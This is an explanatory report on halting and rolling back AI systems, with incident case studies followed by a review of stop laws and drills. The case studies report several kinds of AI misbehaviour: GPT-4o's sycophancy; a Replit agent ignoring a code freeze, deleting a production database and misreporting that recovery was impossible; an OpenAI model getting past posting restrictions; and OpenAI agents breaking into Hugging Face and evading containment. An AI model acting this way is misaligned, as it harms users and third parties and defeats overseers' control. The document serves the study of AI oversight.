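OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers reported before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The model's scores on its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead with the release and later called this "the wrong call".

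The testers couldn't explain their unease, but acting on it would have done fairly little harm, since a delay would have left users with the previous model for a while longer. Releasing a bad update could do much more harm, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure. But OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in under a year, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they nearly always did, their unease about this one was very weak evidence of a problem.

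Many users then reported that the model was excessively agreeable and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the update had gone wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

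OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and make its first change, and it completed the full rollback about five days after the release began. The change to the instructions was an incomplete fix, but much like a pause that takes little effort, it limited the harm while the slower rollback took effect.

OpenAI rolled the model back before it had a full explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the programmer Willison, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account followed on 2 May, four days after the rollback began, but it was still tentative. Several changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal,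 which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI restored the whole previous version, so it didn't have to know which change was responsible. It also gave up any good changes in the update, which was meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent information. The restored model had been serving users until a few days before. Knight had also reversed its latest change, but removing the new code brought back a routine that it had not used for nine years.

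The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of testers' judgements even when the measured results look good.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and later returned to find that it had erased the production database, the live one that the app relied on.

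Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presented the deletion as his claim. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

Lemkin had some warning that the agent was hard to control. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he had learned he would have to work against some of its tendencies. But he received no alert about the deletion, and it had already finished by the time he discovered it.

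The freeze was meant to prevent any change to production systems (Fortune, 2025), but the agent could still run commands that deleted data. The freeze evidently depended on the agent's compliance, like the halt notices that models ignored in Munirathinam's tests. Removing the agent's write access to the database would have enforced it.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. That reply is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, since the agent was wrong about something much easier to check. It told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but LatestLY reproduces his later post reporting that the rollback had worked.

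Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, according to The Stack, although Replit's guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. To recover the data, he needed to know what the service could restore, not why the agent had deleted it. He could have learned this from the guide or Replit's staff. The refund manager should likewise ask the payment provider, not the agent, whether a payment is reversible.

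The rollback described in Replit's guide discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the conversation with the agent. An operator should save the conversation first, since it may be the best record of what happened. Tests would have been a poor guide in this case because the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry.

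Replit offered Lemkin a refund. SFist (2025) reports that the company also announced two immediate fixes, better rollback and separate databases for development and production. The separation is more useful because it should keep an agent that is still building an app away from the live data, so that recovery doesn't depend on a good backup and a user who knows about it.

### A pause for a long-running model

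By mid-2026, OpenAI had an internal model that could work on a problem unattended for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff were using the model on a limited, monitored basis when it began to do things that the company's existing tests had not covered.

In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was working on a public benchmark with instructions for participants to publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and it got past its restrictions and published there. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the result.

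OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It has not published when the incidents occurred or how soon the pause followed. It did diagnose a weakness in its safeguards, which checked actions one at a time and could miss what a sequence of actions was leading to.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of each session and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false.

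OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is thin evidence, because OpenAI published no detection or false alarm rates and tested the safeguards on situations where it already knew the model had misbehaved. It also rated one command as low severity even though the command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out, but it might do serious damage elsewhere.

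By 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. It had made the first version cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. This was a sensible way to restart because OpenAI partly understood the original fault and had put tighter limits on what remained.

OpenAI closed the GitHub post quickly but could not undo its effects, because other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite the post. Another AI company, Prime Intellect, produced one of these entries by running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark. The leaked method was a harmless way to train a small model faster.

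### Hugging Face and OpenAI in July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, contained an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing who was behind it. A week later, OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's public disclosure.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI detects agents probing its research network | On-call staff trace this to a hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
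| 5 July | An alarm follows the failure of a software store that the agents use | OpenAI takes the store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
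| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detects unusual account activity | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the tests and starts removing the agents' access |
| 29 July | OpenAI has found one more version of the research model still in use | OpenAI shuts it down |

#### Containment without a culprit

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly detection uses a language model to sort security signals, and it detected the intrusion because several signals fitted together. Combining signals is a good way to address the base-rate problem if the signals are reasonably independent, but Hugging Face did not publish how often its system raises false alarms.

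Staff could tell that an AI agent system was carrying out the attack, but not which model it ran on or who had started it. They closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, which required knowing what the intruder had touched. With help from other AI models, they analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack material, so they switched to an open model on their own computers.

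The intruders were inside for about two and a half days, according to Hugging Face's later account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion did not reach anyone that quickly.

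Containment may not have been the only reason the attack died down. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that many of the roughly 700 agents involved had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, including every central coordinator the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by then.

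Hugging Face could repair its own systems but could not take back the code and data that had left them. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and one had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face also could not stop the agents at their source. On 19 July, six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face, agents in OpenAI's test environment were still gaining access to systems they were not supposed to reach.

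#### Three weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had more information than Hugging Face's and took longer to stop the agents. On 27 June, responders knew which test the suspicious activity came from and that agents were using the software store to send each other messages, but they advised against stopping the run. Their advice is easier to understand given that the run was a test of hacking ability, where an alarm about hacking is much weaker evidence of trouble than it would be in the refund shop. But stopping would only have interrupted a test, so even a modest chance of a real breakout should have been enough reason to do it.

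On 5 July, OpenAI did act on an alarm, and within the day it found the compromised software store and shut it down. It then blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet the next day. The pause was quick and justified, but the restart failed because OpenAI had repaired the store without dealing with what the agents were trying to do, and the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

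OpenAI connected Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure to its own agents only after the alarm on 19 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already revoked them, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI stopped the active tests shortly after investigating the 19 July alarm, about 23 days after the 27 June alarm. In the early hours of 20 July, its staff also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving those research models, but it then found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after its first containment measures.

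Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alarms as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some could have led to an earlier response. The automatic review system from OpenAI's public products was not active in the tests. OpenAI later applied it to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. The system might also have flagged much of the hacking that the tests legitimately required, and OpenAI gives no false alarm rate.

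Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the company's account of its delays. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alarm of 27 June and the response after 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more believable, but the company still chose what to publish.

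### Comparing the cases

| Case | Earliest signal | What people understood when they acted | Time to stop | What they could not undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 97 unread emails | That positions were growing, but not why | About 45 minutes of trading | The trades |
| GPT-4o | Testers' unease | That the new version behaved badly | About 5 days from the start of release to the end of the rollback | Conversations and their effects |
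| Replit | A user's doubts about the agent | That the data was gone | Too late to stop anything | Little, once the rollback worked |
| Long-running model | Unwanted actions in monitored use | That a series of acceptable steps could break a rule | Not published | The public post |
| Hugging Face | Related security signals | What the intruder had touched, but not who it was | About 2.5 days inside its systems | The copied code and data |
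| OpenAI's agents | An alarm on 27 June, after signs in May | On 27 June, which test was responsible, but not how serious it was | About 23 days from that alarm | The intrusion into another company |

People caused most of the delay. At Knight, about two-thirds of the time between the first email and the end of the faulty trading passed before the market opened, when fixing the server could have prevented the entire loss. At OpenAI, people investigated the alarm of 27 June and decided to let the run continue. A faster off-switch would have made little difference in either case. GPT-4o was the exception, because the rollback itself took a day.

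The cases are some evidence that an operator can stop a system without understanding it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o before it could explain the new one, and Hugging Face removed intruders it could not identify. Knight's staff instead searched for the cause while the system ran, and each minute was expensive. But understanding mattered a great deal in deciding what to do next. Knight removed the wrong code, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests without realising what the agents' messages meant.

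The cases also show how much a rollback depends on what someone prepared beforehand. OpenAI had a recent version of GPT-4o that it knew worked, and Replit had a usable checkpoint, although its agent reported that it didn't. Knight had no comparable state to return to. In the GitHub and Hugging Face cases, information had already reached outsiders, and restoring an earlier copy could not take it back.

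Hindsight makes the early signals look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that Knight's router failed can pick out the 97 emails, but Knight's staff received them as routine messages. To judge whether ignoring them was unreasonable, we would need to know how many similar messages had been false alarms. The same applies to the testers' unease about GPT-4o and the alarm of 27 June.

The five cases are here because they were serious or unusually well documented, so they show what can happen but not how often. Knight's experience proves that a rollback can make a failure worse, but the refund manager can't infer from it how likely her own rollback is to do so.

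## What laws require and what organisations say they can do

Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for disconnecting the company's router when it failed. When OpenAI's agents set off alarms in June 2026, nobody outside the company had the job of stopping them. A law could address both problems by requiring companies to be able to stop an AI system and by giving somebody the authority to order them to do so.

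Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. None of the forty fully covers how the parties involved in a stop should coordinate, what they must preserve and when the system may run again. The survey counts a law for the whole European Union the same as any other instrument, so the count doesn't show how many AI systems the seven cover.

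To follow such a rule, a company needs to know who may order a stop and on what evidence, what must stop, and when operation may resume.

### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether a person can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. Among other things, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

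She must also be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse its decisions. A company therefore can't satisfy Article 14 with a stop button alone. But knowing what a system can and can't do is much less demanding than understanding it step by step. If the refund manager knows that forged courier photographs easily fool her agent, she understands one of its limitations, even if she couldn't explain why it made any particular payment.

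The company that uses the system chooses the overseer and must give her the authority she needs. Article 14 does not specify how much evidence she needs before pressing the button. Article 26 goes a little further by obliging the company to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article has a test for switching the system back on. Perez adds that stop requirements of this kind rarely specify what to do if a system evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

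These duties don't apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Even then, an agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

Lawmakers elsewhere have used similar language. A Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. A California bill would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

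### A stop ordered from outside

In June 2026, the US government stopped two AI models without a law written for the purpose. Perez gives the fullest account. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 used classifiers to send requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

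On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Because the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, Americans lost access too.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor a specific finding about national security.

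Restarting took much longer than stopping. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover staged returns. It was sensible to make the restart depend on blocking the bypass that had prompted the stop, although a classifier that blocks one bypass may not block the next.

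A company needs less evidence to justify a narrow stop than a broad one. Suppose a million small businesses use a model, and each loses $500 for every day without it. A one-day shutdown then costs $500 million. If it would avert $5 billion in harm, the refund manager's rule justifies it only when the chance of that harm is above 10%. If the company can avert the same harm by suspending only the 1,000 accounts causing it, the cost falls to $500,000 and the threshold to 0.01%. A company that can't suspend accounts selectively has to either shut the model down for everyone or leave it running.

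Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". President Trump's executive order on AI security, signed shortly before, contains no such process. It doesn't specify who may halt a deployment, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for new models.

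### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a legal process for stopping powerful models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer outsiders access to such a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The refund shop is far too small to be covered, but the provider of its model might be.

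A covered company would have to be able to take four measures:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

All four work at the model's provider, so refunds already under way could still go out after that provider had fully complied.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a duty to be able to throttle a model, or slow it down, as well. The bill itself requires the Secretary of Homeland Security only to consider mandating throttling, as one of a list of graduated measures. The list also includes moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which is the closest the bill comes to rollback.

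The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of the following would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
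- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the third requires someone to have been harmed, so the Secretary could act before a disaster. The Secretary could also establish the first and third without knowing why the system behaved as it did. The fourth is harder to prove because it depends on the system's goal. It is also very broad. If a hidden instruction in a customer's message made the refund agent pay a fraudster, a lawyer could argue that the model behind it had pursued an unintended goal. But the order would have to be proportionate, so a $95 refund for a kettle should not be enough to justify shutting down a national service.

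The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This might exempt the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The attack doesn't seem to fit the bill's definition of red-teaming, which is testing in a controlled environment, because OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. But it could fall under "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The agents also ran on research models, while the bill is aimed at systems a company already offers to outsiders. Its sponsors may want to close this gap, since a model can escape from a test before anyone sells it.

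After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then verify this. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

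Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the higher penalty would be about 15% of its revenue. Such a company might prefer to pay rather than obey if it expected to win in court within a few weeks. The government could also sue to enforce the law.

The bill has no rule on when a stopped system may start again. A company that accepted the order and repaired the fault would have no set way to prove the system was ready to restart.

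| | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | What must stop | When it may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | An overseer chosen by the company that uses the system | No set level | The high-risk system | No rule |
| The order to Anthropic | The Commerce Department | A demonstrated bypass, with no published finding | Foreign nationals' access to two models | No published rule, but access returned after a repair |
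| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | Output, access or the whole system | No rule |

### Other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch for advanced models, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Its Senate sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, tried to advance it on 16 September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

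Leaving the switch with the company makes sense when the company wants to stop, because it knows its system best. This arrangement helps less if the company receives an alarm and decides to continue, as OpenAI did on 27 June.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is more relevant to the refund shop because it concerns the networks where agents work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the bill in September. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes it as a plan for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write the standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls them guidelines and says they would also cover how to verify who built an agent and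 which uses are acceptable. If companies could ignore the guidelines, the bill's effect would depend on whether customers or insurers insisted on them.

WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could act earlier than under the Kill Switch Act, but they would have to predict a catastrophe rather than establish that an incident had occurred.

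According to Perez, Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI by early October 2026. In November, Gottheimer was promoting a different measure, the American AI Security Act, which would require the government to review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, if the government did not respond to a company's request to reconsider an order, that would count against the company.

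### Objections to a federal switch

The attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to have prompted the drafting of the AI Kill Switch Act, despite concerns reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to it. The sponsor's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The attack may still have hastened the bill's introduction.

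Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a better objection in the same article. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a power immediately against an intrusion. An official who must establish the facts and consult two others couldn't have prevented the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the government might not hear of one until long after it was over. An order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, like OpenAI's tests, if someone told the government about it.

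Thierer thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the concern that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. To limit misuse, the bill would require the Secretary to report each order to Congress and would allow courts to review it. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would also get no direct access to developers' servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself. These safeguards mostly work after the stop, and the vague language about unintended goals would give an administration wide discretion. But the government stopped Fable without this bill, by an unpublished order. A law with named triggers and a right of appeal would probably make misuse harder than it is under such orders.

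Many businesses would suffer if a widely used model suddenly went offline. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the Kill Switch Act would exempt nearly all doctors from that requirement, but their software could still stop working if it ran on a covered model that was shut down.

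The graduated measures partly address this objection, since slowing a model down or disabling one capability disrupts less than a shutdown. Moving to an earlier model could also keep services running, though the refund shop's agent might behave differently on a model nobody had tested it with. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, advises businesses to list the models they depend on and prepare fallbacks. This is good advice even if the bill fails, because a fault at the provider can also take a model offline. The shop's drills, in which staff process refunds by hand, would also prepare them for a government order.

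Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Guccione sees a baseline as an improvement on trusting each vendor's assurances. The bill gives Thierer's concern some support, because it requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't expressly require them to test it regularly. It requires officials to verify a shutdown only after they have ordered one, so a fault might not be discovered until the shutdown is needed.

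Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and an order to a company can't stop copies that the company doesn't run. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website quotes him calling this "a difficult problem" and reports that the bill as written wouldn't affect such models. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally. These are strong objections to the idea that one law could stop all dangerous AI, but weaker objections to a law about the most capable commercial models, which mostly run on servers their providers control.

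Perez would add emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level. Such an order could stop an open model on rented cloud servers, but not one on a private machine. He would also require companies to maintain a stop mechanism at every point where someone can halt an agent, and give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop one. For the refund agent, these duties could cover the harness and the payment provider, which the Kill Switch Act largely leaves out.

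### What organisations say they can stop

Many organisations may be unable to stop their own agents. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

Because of the word "tested", the 79% would include an organisation with a working stop button that nobody had tried, as well as one with no button. The figure therefore doesn't show that four in five organisations would fail to stop an agent. The other 21% may also be too confident, since all six frameworks in Khan's tests failed at least one check of their pause and stop functions.

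If the 459 organisations were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether they resemble other organisations. A company that sells data-security software also benefits from alarming results. ITPro presents the result as a widening gap because Kiteworks had forecast 60%, but that shows only that the forecast was too optimistic. Measuring whether organisations had become worse at stopping agents would require answers to the same question from a year earlier.

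Companies have started selling products for controlling AI agents, such as Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" and Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026. Published descriptions of these two products don't mention recovering a payment that another company has already accepted.

A small shop may not need a special product. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, recommends in IT Brew that organisations list all their agents, divide them into small groups, and give each agent's work its own identity. They can then use their cloud service's ordinary controls to limit or revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would also route agents' requests through a gateway that checks for sudden bursts of calls, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission refusals. The gateway would detect the refund agent repeatedly trying to use a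 revoked key.

IT Brew raises the question of whether the software's vendor or the customer's own staff should stop the agent. No product can settle this, so the refund shop should do so in its contract. Otherwise, the manager may call the vendor at 2 a.m. and learn that only her own company can authorise a halt.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to test whether an organisation can stop an agent. Staff order the agent to stop, then check that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass the drill, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

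The article describes the aim as making sure that agents will obey, but the drill it proposes is better than a test of obedience because it checks an agent's access and activity. This would catch an agent that acknowledged the order while its harness finished a payment. The article also recommends that organisations test agents in teams, because OpenAI's agents did things together that a test of one agent could have missed.

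The refund shop could run such a drill with small payments to its own test account:

1. Start several refunds, including one through a deliberately slow tool, and let a sub-agent handle some of them.
2. Press the stop button and note the time.
3. Try the agent's keys, and those of its sub-agents.
4. Wait, then ask the payment provider which payments arrived after the stop.
5. Restart the agent and check that it doesn't pay anyone twice.

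One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop works. After 20 successes in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. The shop could automate most of these drills on a test copy of its system, and repeat a few on the real one whenever it adds a tool or changes the harness. Even 300 successes with a well-behaved agent wouldn't show that the stop works on one that tries to evade it.

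Drills should include the people who would have to stop the agent. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area subway station in February 2026, in which an escalator caught a man's clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button required no permission or technical knowledge. In the refund shop, the night clerk may also doubt that she is allowed to stop an agent that handles $36,000 an hour. At least some drills should therefore take place at night, without the manager.
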